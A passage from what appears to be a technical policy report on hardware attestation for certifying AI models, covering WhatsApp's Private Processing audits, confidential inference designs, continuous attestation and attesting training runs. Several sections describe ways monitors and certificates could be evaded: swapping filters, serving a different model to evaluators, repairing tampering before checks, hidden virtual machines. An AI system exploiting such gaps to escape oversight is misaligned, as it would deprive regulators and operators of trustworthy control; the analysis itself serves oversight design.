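| The report contained no fresh number from the app | Someone who breaks into one server once replays its report and keys indefinitely | Put a number from each connection into the report |

Either of the first two flaws would have let an attacker read the messages while the user still saw a genuine chip, a valid signature and the expected measurement. The measurement was correct but did not cover everything that determined how the server behaved. Trail of Bits recommends treating every unmeasured input as hostile, and expects other TEE services to contain similar mistakes.

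The other four high-severity findings concerned parts of the system outside the measurement itself. WhatsApp's app did not check that a report came from one of Meta's own machines, so it would also have accepted a report from a chip in an attacker's laboratory. The virtual machines that used GPUs did not verify Nvidia's attestation. The log did not enforce separate namespaces for different kinds of entry. Outsiders could not rebuild the server image from its source code.

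Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why in the review's appendix, so it at least partly fixed every finding of high or medium severity. Meta also began publishing the identities of its authorised machines in external logs, a form of the custody statement that cloud providers have been slow to adopt. But in April 2026 Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge.

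Trail of Bits graded the findings by their threat to privacy, and a certifier might rank them differently. One informational finding is that entries in the transparency log never expire. This may not matter to a user whose messages stay private under an old version of the software, but a regulator that has withdrawn approval from that version needs phones to stop accepting it. Another is that the servers stored models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file can contain code that runs when the server opens it, so anyone who treats the weights as harmless data could miss a way to change the server's behaviour.

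The second firm, NCC Group (2025), examined parts of the service that bear more directly on safety, including the choice of model, the system prompts for the summaries and for an "output guard" model, and the proofs that tie prompts to the public log. Meta had therefore opened at least some safety-relevant text, as well as the server software, to outside verification. NCC Group reported 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

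Both reviews date from August 2025. Meta has since twice revised *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), its technical guide to the system, most recently in October 2026. Anyone relying on the reviews would need to know how much the service has changed.

### A design for hiding the prompt and the weights

The best public account of how a frontier developer might build such a service is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs. The paper considers three parties: the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the servers. Each assumes that the other two may be hostile. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the data's owner wants to keep the prompts and answers secret. A service can meet either goal without meeting the other.

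The weights are protected much as in NVIDIA's design, with a key service that releases the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation report passes. The customer can encrypt prompts so that only the TEE can read them, or the server's operator can decrypt them first and pass them on. The second option protects the weights from the operator but not the customer's data, so a customer can't tell from "runs in a TEE" alone whether the operator can read their data.

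Much of the paper concerns ways to get this wrong. The position of the key service is a good example:

- A cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but a thief who takes over an administrator's account can edit the access policy and request the key from anywhere.
- A service on the model owner's machines removes this risk. The owner then has to protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly, both of which are hard.
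- A service inside the TEE keeps the key there permanently. RAND's guidance on securing weights effectively requires this for the most dangerous models, although some TEEs lack the storage to make it easy.

Old software is another danger. Suppose a company replaces a serving program that has a security hole but forgets to stop the key service from accepting the old version. An attacker can then run the old program on a genuine chip, pass attestation, and exploit the hole to read the weights. A certifier would likewise need to remove vulnerable versions from its list of approved measurements.

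Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE and to have assurance that the binary matches it. If the build is not reproducible, specialists can compare the binary with the source code, or a third party can own the program and publish it prebuilt.

The design was not meant for certification and would need changes to support it, because the program in the TEE is a generic loader that accepts weights from outside and runs them. This is a sensible engineering choice, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the same program can serve many models and may seldom need to change. But the software measurement would be the same for any two models served this way. A customer could establish that the server is a genuine inference system that will not leak prompts, but not which model is answering.

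### What the large providers offer

In September 2026, Ansari found no attested inference at the model interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon. This finding is now out of date for OpenAI.

OpenAI announced on 25 November that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while they pass through "attested confidential environments", which customers can supposedly verify independently. OpenAI lists the feature as an alpha and is acquiring more hardware for it, but has set no date for a general release. OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report. Without a list of what the chips measure, nobody outside the trial can judge whether the attestation reports identify the model.

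A companion system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some threats appear only when several conversations are viewed together, such as when someone splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions. Automated software examines the customer's stored conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem. The conversations stay on the customer's own systems or, in a version under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The announcement does not mention attestation, so it gives a regulator no hardware evidence that this monitoring is running.

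Anthropic's public position is less advanced. The company says it is building confidential inference, and *OpenPcc* notes that Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs gives a high-level overview but no usable implementation. Business customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since opened a trial of a misuse-monitoring system that lets companies keep their own data, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

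Microsoft was early to offer confidential inference through a model interface, announcing a preview in 2024. The preview covered only Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech, so it provides little evidence about the large language models that most concern regulators.

Attestation is not yet available to most users of the leading models. Cohere's customers can already use it, and customers in OpenAI's trial may get it soon.

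### From a private prompt to a certified model

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March, together with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The developer then deploys both in an attested service like Cohere's. In June, a regulator wants to know whether customers are getting that model with that filter. The service's existing attestation report shows that prompts go to a genuine TEE running approved serving software, but it needs several additions to show that the model and filter are the ones the evaluator tested.

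To attest the weights, the serving program must either hash them as it loads them and add the result to the attestation report, or reject any file that doesn't match an expected hash that the developer put in the measured configuration. At the speed Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, hashing a model with 400 billion weights would take about 23 minutes. That is a modest delay at start-up for a server that runs for weeks, and splitting the file among several processor cores would shorten it.

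The attested hash of a model's weights means little unless the evaluator knows which hash belonged to the tested model. Evaluators often test through the developer's interface and never see the weights file, but they could get the hash by running their tests on the attested service and keeping the attestation reports. The developer could still recognise the evaluator's account and send it a safer model, but the hash in the evaluator's reports would then differ from the one that customers later receive.

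Good evaluators also test a model with its filters off, so the software they test intentionally differs from the public version. If the chip combined everything into a single measurement, the two reports would never match. The weights therefore need their own hash, separate from the filter and the serving program, so that the regulator can confirm that the weights are identical and examine the other differences individually.

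A single unmeasured setting can change what a server does, as with WhatsApp's environment variables. The serving program should either measure each setting that affects the answers or restrict it to harmless values. Prompts, tools and memory that change between requests are harder to handle, and may change too often for any fixed hash to cover.

An attestation report can show that the filter's program and weights were loaded, but not that the server used them. The regulator also needs someone to read the serving code and confirm that every prompt and answer goes through the filter, and that the code withholds the answer if the filter crashes or takes too long. Otherwise a developer could load the approved filter, let it fail under heavy traffic and serve unfiltered answers for months while every hash still matched. Trail of Bits recommends deliberately making components misbehave to see how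 the rest of the system responds, and a certifier should probably require such tests.

If the filter runs on another machine, the serving program has to check that machine's attestation report too, much as Cohere's proxy checks the server's. Monitoring across many conversations is harder to certify. A report could identify the monitoring program, but the program also needs a complete history of the conversations, and someone could leave some out.

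In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and attestation can strengthen safety measures as well as privacy. This seems right for filters that run inside the TEE. Encryption would prevent a filter outside the TEE from reading the prompt, so the developer has to put the filter inside, where the chip can measure it.

A user who checks an attestation report learns about only one connection, so someone has to gather this evidence for the regulator. Customers could forward the certificates that Cohere attaches to its responses, or the regulator could open ordinary accounts and collect its own. But a developer that offers an attested service to banks may sell the same model to everyone else through an ordinary interface that produces no reports. The certification would therefore have to name the attested interface and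 cover only that interface, unless other evidence accounted for the rest of the developer's computers.

With these additions, an auditor could certify that answers from a particular interface came from the tested weights, running under serving code the auditor had read, provided nobody had extracted a chip's signing key. Most of the additions require ordinary engineering. Hashing the weights is probably the easiest, and a developer that already runs an attested service could do it without waiting for a regulator.

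However, a service can be certified even if its operator can read prompts. A developer could run a measured model and a measured filter while keeping logs for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models. Regulators might prefer this, because they could use the logs to investigate after something went wrong. Under OpenAI's approach, investigators would have the category and severity of an alert, plus whatever the customer chose to share.

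## Whether an AI system can be identified by a fixed hash

A hash-based certificate treats an AI system as a fixed set of files. Once someone approves the files, anyone can recognise the approved system by its hash. Trzupek's talk for the security company DigiCert, *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, gives the example of an MRI scanner with a diagnostic AI model. The regulator wants the hospital to run only the cleared version, so a verifier checks that the model's hash in the attestation report matches that version's hash.

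This suits the scanner reasonably well, because regulators clear such machines as a fixed configuration and hospitals may run them unchanged for years. Most AI services change far more often. Suppose a company patches its operating system monthly and updates its serving program every two weeks. Each week it edits both its safety filter and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation), and it replaces the model twice a year. That makes 144 changes a year, or about one every two and a half days. If every change voids the certificate and approval takes a week, the service will almost never have a valid one.

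### An objection from 2004

Computer scientists objected to identifying software by its hash long before efforts to certify chatbots began. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) called the attestation methods of the time static, inexpressive and incompatible with the mixed, open systems that people actually use. A hash identifies a program but doesn't describe what it does, and two different programs that behave identically have unrelated hashes. The number of acceptable systems also grows quickly with the number of components. If a machine has ten components, each with four acceptable versions, there are 4^10 (about a million) acceptable combinations, each with its own combined hash.

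Haldar and colleagues proposed instead to attest what a program does. The program runs inside a virtual machine, like those used for Java, which can inspect the code and track where its data goes. The hardware measures this virtual machine in the usual way. The virtual machine then enforces a rule, such as "this program never sends the user's files over the network", and attests that the program follows it. The developer can update the program freely as long as the rule still holds. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing application. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, a commentary on the paper, Bechtold (2005) says this approach comes closer to the real purpose of attestation, which is to find out whether a program behaves maliciously.

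Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, also worried that a report revealing a computer's exact software would let the recipient discriminate against particular operating systems and their makers. A bank could, for example, turn away every customer who does not use Windows. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted the computer to prove only that it has a required property. Their method, as Bechtold (2005) explains in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, translates required properties into concrete configurations and back. Someone might certify that configurations A, B and C all keep one user's data away from another's. A computer running B would then show that it has the property without revealing which of the three it runs.

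One proposal still needs the hash of the virtual machine, and the other still needs somebody to judge each configuration and vouch for its hash. But both certify the software's behaviour instead of its identity, and behaviour is what AI regulators usually care about.

The properties regulators want from AI models are much harder to establish than those discussed in the 2004 papers. A virtual machine can block a network connection, but it cannot detect from a model's arithmetic whether the model is about to give dangerous advice, and nobody can reliably determine this from the weights either. People have to estimate such properties by testing, as with the accuracy and fairness measurements in Laminator's signed records. A test result applies to the system as it was when tested, so certifiers still have to decide which later changes leave the result valid.

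### One assistant, eleven changes

An AI assistant that answers hospital staff's questions about medicines might search a drug database, call an online dose calculator, keep notes between conversations and pass its answers through a safety filter. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point for attesting such a system. It is a public draft from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The draft recommends measuring the weights, configuration files, system prompt and filter rules, and signing a list of the data sources that the model may consult.

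Suppose the developer does all this and lists the database and calculator by network address. An auditor then certifies the assistant. The table shows what happens to the certificate after each of eleven changes.

| Change | Does an attested hash change? | Could the answers change? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer installs a security patch for the operating system | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| The developer saves the same weights in a different file format | Yes | No |
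| The developer corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt | Yes | Probably very little |
| The developer stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | Yes | Yes, often slightly |
| The developer loads an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model for a task | Yes | Yes, perhaps a great deal |
| The hospital's software requests more random word choices | No | Yes |
| The server handles more questions at once | No | Occasionally |
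| A pharmacist edits a page in the drug database | No | Yes |
| The supplier updates the dose calculator at the same address | No | Yes |
| The assistant saves a note about how one ward likes its answers | No | Yes |
| The filter downloads a new list of blocked phrases overnight | No | Yes |

If a certificate is tied to a fixed hash, a security patch, a new file format or a spelling correction voids it, even though the AI system is no more dangerous than before. A company that needs approval for every patch may leave a known security hole open for weeks, and a regulator who sees harmless hash mismatches every few days may stop investigating mismatches at all.

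It is worse when the certificate stays valid after a change that matters. If the calculator's supplier confuses micrograms with milligrams, the assistant may recommend a thousand times the right dose while every hash still matches, because the weights, the prompt and the filter are exactly those the auditor approved.

The randomness of a language model's word choice can have a large effect on its output. The model gives each possible next word a score, z, and picks the word with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the right drug has a score of 5, a drug with a similar name has a score of 2, and every other word has a negligible chance of being picked. The chance of the wrong drug is then 1 / (1 + e^(3/T)), which is 0.2% at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7% at 1 and 18% at 2. An auditor who tested the assistant at 0.5 would therefore have learned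 little about its safety at 2.

The number of questions a system handles at once can affect its answers because computers round their results. If a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A busy GPU may group its sums differently from an idle one, and when two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The rest of the answer follows from that word. Most of these differences are harmless, but because of them, identical files, settings and questions do not guarantee identical answers.

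Measuring more of the system catches more harmful changes, but it also makes the certificate lapse after legitimate ones. The draft framework lets developers list document collections by hash instead of by address. If a drug database were listed this way, the certificate would lapse when someone entered a wrong dose, but also whenever a pharmacist corrected one.

The framework's method for identifying the weights needs a change before certifiers could use it. Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues think hashing them at start-up would take too long. They rely instead on authenticated encryption, which attaches a short tag to the encrypted file, and decryption fails if the file and tag do not match. They call this equivalent to hashing, but that holds only against an outsider who lacks the key. A company that holds the key to its own model can encrypt any other model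 with it, and decryption will succeed. Spina and colleagues add that the system should record the resulting digest, but recording the tag alone would not be enough. With AES-GCM, the encryption method the framework mentions, someone who knows the key can make a different file match the same tag by adjusting a few bytes. A certifier should insist on an ordinary hash of the weights, even if it delays each start by several minutes.

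### After the launch

After a server passes its start-up check, it can load unauthorised code, or an intruder can install a rootkit, which is malicious code that hides inside the operating system's kernel. Spina and colleagues propose continuous attestation, in which the machine collects evidence for as long as it runs, every 60 seconds by default.

The framework sorts the evidence into three layers. Platform evidence covers the chip and its firmware, and image evidence covers the software and model files. Runtime evidence, the new layer, comes from programs inside the TEE that monitor the running system. These programs hash the kernel's table of system calls to check whether anyone has redirected it, compare the loaded kernel modules with an approved list, and check each new process and outgoing network connection against the service's normal behavior.

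Another program, inside or right beside the TEE, checks the evidence and publishes a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail. Because this check runs locally, the machine does not have to export gigabytes of private memory every minute. If a machine reports nothing for two intervals, the system automatically publishes a fail. After a fail, the key service withdraws the machine's keys, and Spina and colleagues advise the operator to start a replacement instead of repairing the old machine. Because a badly configured checking program could sign false passes, they also want the system to measure that program's rules. In a certification scheme, an auditor would need to approve those rules.

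For the hospital assistant, this would reveal an intruder's program or a connection to an unlisted database within about a minute. It would not reveal a wrong dose in the approved database, because the monitoring checks where connections go, not what passes through them. The framework leaves changes in a model's answers to outside monitoring services and does not yet define how those services should report. Spina and colleagues also warn that much AI software is written in Python, which can load code while running without the file-hashing tool detecting it. They report no tests of the framework, which recommends the kind of runtime monitoring that Invary sells.

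Trzupek points out that shutting down a model immediately after a failed check may be sensible in an office but hazardous when a patient is inside a scanner. He would enforce checks at start-up and when the machine requests its keys, repeat them between procedures, and define a safe fallback mode. This means a system that has just failed a check may finish the scan.

### A game against someone who can repair the damage

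Checking more often does not help much if an adversary can undo its changes before each check. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats attestation as a game. The adversary can corrupt parts of the machine and later restore them, while the attestation system can take measurements and choose their order. The adversary wins if the verifier approves the machine while some part of it is corrupt. A system that never approves anything would always win, so the aim is to approve sound machines while catching a realistic adversary. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the MITRE framework, so the two works are not independent.

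Their example is a computer that filters emails on their way from a restricted network to an open one. Suppose an adversary has already corrupted its kernel, and the attestation system checks the filter's settings before it checks the kernel:

1. The attestation system hashes the settings file and finds the approved version.
2. The adversary uses the corrupt kernel to replace the file with weaker settings.
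3. The adversary repairs the kernel.
4. The attestation system checks the kernel and finds nothing wrong.

The verifier approves a machine that lets forbidden emails through. If the attestation system checks the kernel first, it finds the corruption. To succeed, the adversary would then have to repair the kernel before the check and corrupt it again in the few seconds before the system reaches the settings file, which is much harder. Thomas and colleagues generalise this into a rule that a system should measure each layer before the layers that depend on it.

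The email filter was built on an ordinary Linux computer with an emulated security chip. A full check took 5.48 seconds on average, of which the kernel took 5.05. Running a check every 15 seconds reduced the number of emails processed by only 1.3%. Software then searched for every sequence of corruptions and repairs that would fool the verifier.

An adversary who could corrupt anything at any time won. The search found no attack once Thomas and colleagues excluded three kinds of adversary: one who tampers with the firmware, one who can corrupt a component in the seconds during a check, and one who tailors an attack to the measuring tools' weak points. Allowing any one of these again let the adversary win.

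These exclusions are reasonable for a hacker who breaks in from outside, but poorly suited to a dishonest company under certification, which owns the firmware, can see each check arrive and has had months to study the tools. Continuous attestation is therefore probably most useful to an honest company that wants to find intruders and its own mistakes. Thomas and colleagues sketch a design on AMD's confidential virtual machines that would remove one of the weak points by preventing the kernel from altering the memory of the program that checks it, but they have not built this design.

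### What attestation could mean for an agent

Thomas and colleagues also advise starting a new process for every email, so that a malicious message cannot affect how the machine handles the next one. A chatbot can do this by starting each conversation from a clean state, but an AI agent often cannot, because it carries out a task over many steps and needs to remember what it has done.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) says that agents also differ from other AI systems because they call outside tools, plan sequences of actions, hand parts of a job to other agents and store information for later. Each step may be within an agent's permissions, but together the steps may produce a result that nobody approved. For instance, an agent permitted to read patient records and send emails can email those records.

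Attesting an agent's capabilities may mean attesting its permissions or its abilities, and permissions are easier to attest. Under A2A, a protocol that Google published in 2025 for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its capabilities, which other agents use to decide what work to give it. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that these relationships between agents lack cryptographically verifiable accountability. DigiCert's proposed "AI Agent Passport" would help by providing a signed credential that states who owns the agent, what it may do, which other agents it may deal with and where its model came from. According to Trzupek, the passport can also include a receipt showing that the agent started in an attested environment.

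A passport of this sort could establish that the hospital assistant has no permission to order drugs, but not that it is unable to talk a nurse into ordering them. Evaluators can only estimate that ability by testing, and it may change when the assistant gets a better search tool or a longer memory.

A record of actions avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns what the agent did rather than what it might do. Sokolov proposes an "action evidence package" that lists each action, who authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome, with the entries chained so that later tampering can be detected. When the package is combined with a signed report from the hardware, each action gets one verdict on its authorisation (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and another on the platform (attested, contested or expired). The most revealing case is an action that appears authorised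 in the log although the hardware evidence does not match the approved software.

Such a record cannot be confirmed by running the agent again, because the agent's output is partly random. Sokolov explains that a repeatable run would require the hardware to measure the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator, and would still work only on a numerical setup with identical rounding. A chained record also cannot reveal an action that the software never logged. To prevent such omissions, every tool call would have to pass through a measured gateway that logs the call before letting it proceed. Even a complete record is more useful for investigating harm afterward than for preventing it.

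Agents that write and run their own code are the hardest case for a fixed hash. At launch, the chip can measure the model, the system prompt, the Python interpreter and the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Ten minutes later, the agent may be running a program that did not exist at launch. The machine could hash that program too, but nobody has a reference value to compare it with. The verifier can't reject every unknown program without stopping the agent from doing its job, and if it accepts whatever the interpreter runs, it learns nothing about the program.

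The launch state is still useful, mostly as a description of the limits placed on the agent. The sandbox's rules, the addresses the agent can reach and the passwords it holds can all stay fixed while its code changes. The virtual machine of Haldar and colleagues worked in much the same way, enforcing rules on programs that no one had inspected. A certifier could say, for example, that the agent can contact only three named databases, whatever code it writes.

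That guarantee is useful, but much weaker than "this agent is safe". It assumes that the sandbox has no holes, and it does not limit what the agent does inside the boundary. For example, an agent that can write to a patient database can write something false there. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring would also miss secrets hidden in permitted traffic, and they leave attestation of agents that work together to future research.

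### Keeping a certificate useful through change

Measuring every input is the most direct answer to the gaps in the hospital assistant's certificate. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, suggest a way to do so without starting again after each change. They divide a language model service into its environment, hardware, weights and software libraries, and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The system hashes the four components, combines the results in pairs, and combines the pairs into a single value called the root:

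root = H(H(environment || hardware) || H(weights || libraries))

If the libraries change, the system only has to rehash the libraries, their pair and the root. It can reuse the hash of the weights, which take by far the longest to hash. With a thousand components, one change would require about eleven hashes. Sun and Evans give no measurements, but the method is well established elsewhere.

Sun and Evans suggest sorting the component hashes so that the order of processing makes no difference. Suppose a company has a strict filter for the public and a loose one for its own testers. If someone swaps the two files, the set of hashes stays the same, and so does the root. Including each component's role in its hash would prevent this, much as Chantasantitam and colleagues attach a position number to each training record.

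A more basic limitation is that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is valid. If the hashes cover every input, including the question, the retrieved documents and the agent's notes, almost every answer comes from a combination that nobody has seen before. The regulator then has an excellent record for investigating an error such as a wrong dose, but can no longer recognise an approved system in advance by its hash.

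Certifying a range of permitted settings would allow small changes. The certificate might allow any temperature up to 1, any of five system prompts and any of three filters, and the measured serving program would reject everything else. The MITRE framework has a suitable mechanism, which was designed to stop a customer's rogue employee from approving a tampered kernel. The platform vendor sets some reference values that the customer cannot override, and the customer may add data sources only within the vendor's limits. In a certification scheme, the auditor could set the limits and let the company change settings within them.

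A certificate that covers a range of configurations does not guarantee that anyone tested the exact system in use. Five prompts, three filters, four adapters and two levels of numerical precision make 120 combinations. An auditor will probably test a handful and hope that the rest behave similarly. Testing the extremes may not be enough, because a model can behave well with the shortest and longest prompts and badly with one in between.

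The auditor could also certify the update process and let it approve new versions. In DigiCert's scheme, engineers fine-tune a model inside a TEE, and every change produces a new signed version while the old one remains on file. An auditor might also require each version to pass a set of safety tests before the process signs it. This resembles property-based attestation, because the signature would indicate that the version with the new hash still has the required property. Trzupek notes that standard formats for publishing the reference values of weights and adapters do not yet exist, so each scheme would have to define its own.

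With this method, it is possible that no independent person ever examines the version that customers use. The tests also become less informative if the company learns what they contain and trains its models to pass them. An auditor could use an attested audit to keep the questions secret, and could replace them regularly, but someone would still have to notice when a new ability requires a new kind of test.

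Re-testing after every change gives the strongest evidence but is the hardest to keep up. Automated tests are cheap, but expert work is expensive. Repeating Brundage and colleagues' most basic audit, at $300,000 or more, after each of 144 changes a year would cost over $43 million. In practice, most changes would get only the automated tests, which miss problems that nobody thought to look for.

Frequent testing also causes statistical problems. If each test has a 5% chance of failing a version that is no worse than the last, 144 tests a year will produce about seven false alarms. Small declines can also add up undetected. If the rule allows a drop of one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates that each lose half a point will all pass, leaving the service five points worse. Each new version should therefore be compared with the one the auditor originally examined.

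None of these methods would be adequate alone for the hospital assistant, but different methods suit different parts of it. A workable rule for when a change voids the certificate might look like this:

| Change | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|
| A security patch from a reproducible build, with the model, prompt and filter untouched | It stays valid, and the auditor adds the new hash to the approved list |
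| A setting, prompt or data source within the certified range | It stays valid |
| A prompt or filter outside the range, or compressed weights | The auditor suspends it until the new version passes automated tests against the original |
| A new model, an adapter from outside the range, or a tool that can act on the outside world | It lapses until the auditor has examined the system again |
| Code that an agent writes while running | It never covered this code, only the sandbox |

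The rule works only if each component has its own hash, so that the verifier can see, for example, that the kernel has changed but the weights have not.

The rule does not catch changes that leave the hash the same, such as an edited page in the drug database or an update to the supplier's calculator. The certificate should list these parts as not covered. The auditor could still test the live assistant several times a year, without warning and through an ordinary user's account, by asking it for doses that a pharmacist has already worked out.

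## Whether attestation can cover large training runs and undeclared computing

The hospital assistant stays the same between updates, so a certifier can list the files that should be on the server. A model in training changes at every step, and its final weights do not exist until the run ends, so a training certificate has to describe a process. Its issuer would state that a specific program, run with specific settings, starting weights and data, produced weights with a specific hash.

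A regulator could use such a certificate to check that a developer left out forbidden data. If the program also counted its steps, the regulator could check how much computing the run used. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) points out that the EU has no independent way to verify how much computing a run used and relies on what developers report.

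Yonadav Shavit set out the basic plan in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on each AI chip would periodically save a snapshot of the weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later take the records of a sample of chips and check, on computers both sides trusted, that the claimed training leads from one snapshot to the next. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to later research. In April 2026, Ansari rated this kind of proof technically plausible but still without a working prototype.

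That rating is slightly harsh, because researchers have built several of the parts separately. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system signs a complete record of a training run, though only for a small model on one GPU. Nvidia has extended attestation to larger groups of chips, and two research teams have found that training leaves a recognisable trace in a GPU's power use. These parts are not yet enough to certify a frontier model, which developers train on thousands of GPUs at once.

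### Why training is harder to attest than serving

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 GPUs, in servers of eight. Each of the 1,250 servers can produce a valid attestation report, but no server trains the model alone. Each one computes adjustments to the weights from its own share of the data, and the servers then average their adjustments. If four servers compute adjustments of 2, 4, 1 and 1 for a weight, they all add the average, 2. Someone who controls the network could change the third adjustment from 1 to 9 in transit, and they would all add 4. Every report would still be valid, because every server ran the approved program.

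NVIDIA's reference design does not protect network connections between applications, and NVIDIA expects developers to secure them. For a training run to be certified, each server would have to encrypt and sign its traffic with a key that appears in its attestation report, and refuse traffic from any machine that had not passed attestation. The cryptography is ordinary, but the servers exchange enormous amounts of data at every training step, so any delay from encrypting and signing it would recur throughout the run.

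Hardware failures also interrupt large runs. If a GPU fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a group of 10,000 has a failure every five hours, or about 430 in a 90-day run. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which contain the weights, the internal state of the training program and its place in the data, and restart from the latest one after a failure. A checkpoint usually sits on storage that the company controls, where someone could replace it. The training program therefore has to hash each checkpoint when saving it, and the restarted program has to confirm the hash before continuing.

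Engineers also change things during the run. They might fix a bug, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or drop a data source that turns out to be full of errors. A certificate that allowed only one program and one list of settings would rule out normal practice, so it makes more sense to certify the run in segments:

| Segment | Starting checkpoint | Program and settings | Data | Final checkpoint |
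|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | Random weights (P) | Version 1 | First batch of documents | Q |
| Restart after a hardware failure | Q | Version 1 | Next batch | R |
| Restart after a bug fix | R | Version 2 | Next batch, without one faulty source | S |

The final checkpoint of each training stage has to match the starting checkpoint of the next, and the auditor has to read both versions of the program. The certificate would then tie the finished model, S, to everything that went into it, but it would not cover branches that the company abandoned. An engineer could go back to checkpoint Q, train on different data and keep the result as a second model, and the chain from P to S would still be valid.

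Reinforcement learning is harder to describe in such a table because the model generates much of its training data as it goes, so the hash of the data is unknown in advance. The auditor would have to examine the program that sets the tasks and scores the answers, along with any outside tools the model could use.

Finally, an inspector who repeats a segment will probably not get exactly the same weights, because of the same rounding differences that affected the hospital's busy server. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow. Suppose two runs differ at first by one part in ten million and the difference doubles every 50 steps. After 100 steps it is still negligible, but after 1,000 it is about 10%. The inspector therefore can't compare hashes and has to accept any result within some tolerance. Short segments keep the tolerance small, but it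 still gives a dishonest developer a little room to steer the weights.

### How many GPUs one environment can hold

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support workloads spread across several GPUs. The claim came from a 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, the designers of flexHEGs, but Nvidia's documents show that it was out of date.

When NVIDIA announced the general release of Protected PCIe for its H100 and H200 chips, it described a single confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, but the mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve speed. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* from August 2025 limit the mode to configurations with all eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

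Multi-GPU support took longer to reach Blackwell chips. The same release notes list the B200 for single-GPU use only. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user complains that NVLink does not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and learns that support will come in a later release. A later post confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with a newer driver. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

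NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as one security domain, and the company calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that manufacturers were building these systems for delivery to customers in the autumn.

| System | Most GPUs in one protected environment | Environments needed for 10,000 GPUs |
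|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, original mode | 1 | 10,000 |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | 1,250 |
| B200 or B300 | 8 | 1,250 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 139 |

Ansari is still right on the broader point that the technology does not yet cover an entire frontier training cluster. Even with the newest racks, someone has to combine 139 sets of evidence and secure the traffic between racks. But that is a far smaller job than doing the same for 10,000 separate GPUs, and it seems to require engineering more than research.

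Confidential mode has caused only a small slowdown in measurements, at least for serving. NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion weights on a B300 server with confidential mode on and off, using two prompt lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. With it on, the server produced 1.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, with an average of 3.9% fewer over the 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests. Both versions ran in a virtual machine, so the comparison leaves out any slowdown from the virtual machine itself.

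The slowdown in training is hard to predict from this. NVIDIA attributes most of the slowdown in serving to a small delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, which matters less when the pieces are large. Training usually involves large pieces, so the slowdown within one server could be even smaller. Encrypting traffic between servers would slow training further, and a test on one server does not measure that effect.

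### Computing that no report covers

Even a perfect training certificate would not show what else the company trained, including on the same machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the attested one and run a different model there without monitoring. The hardware isolates the two, so software in the attested virtual machine cannot detect the other.

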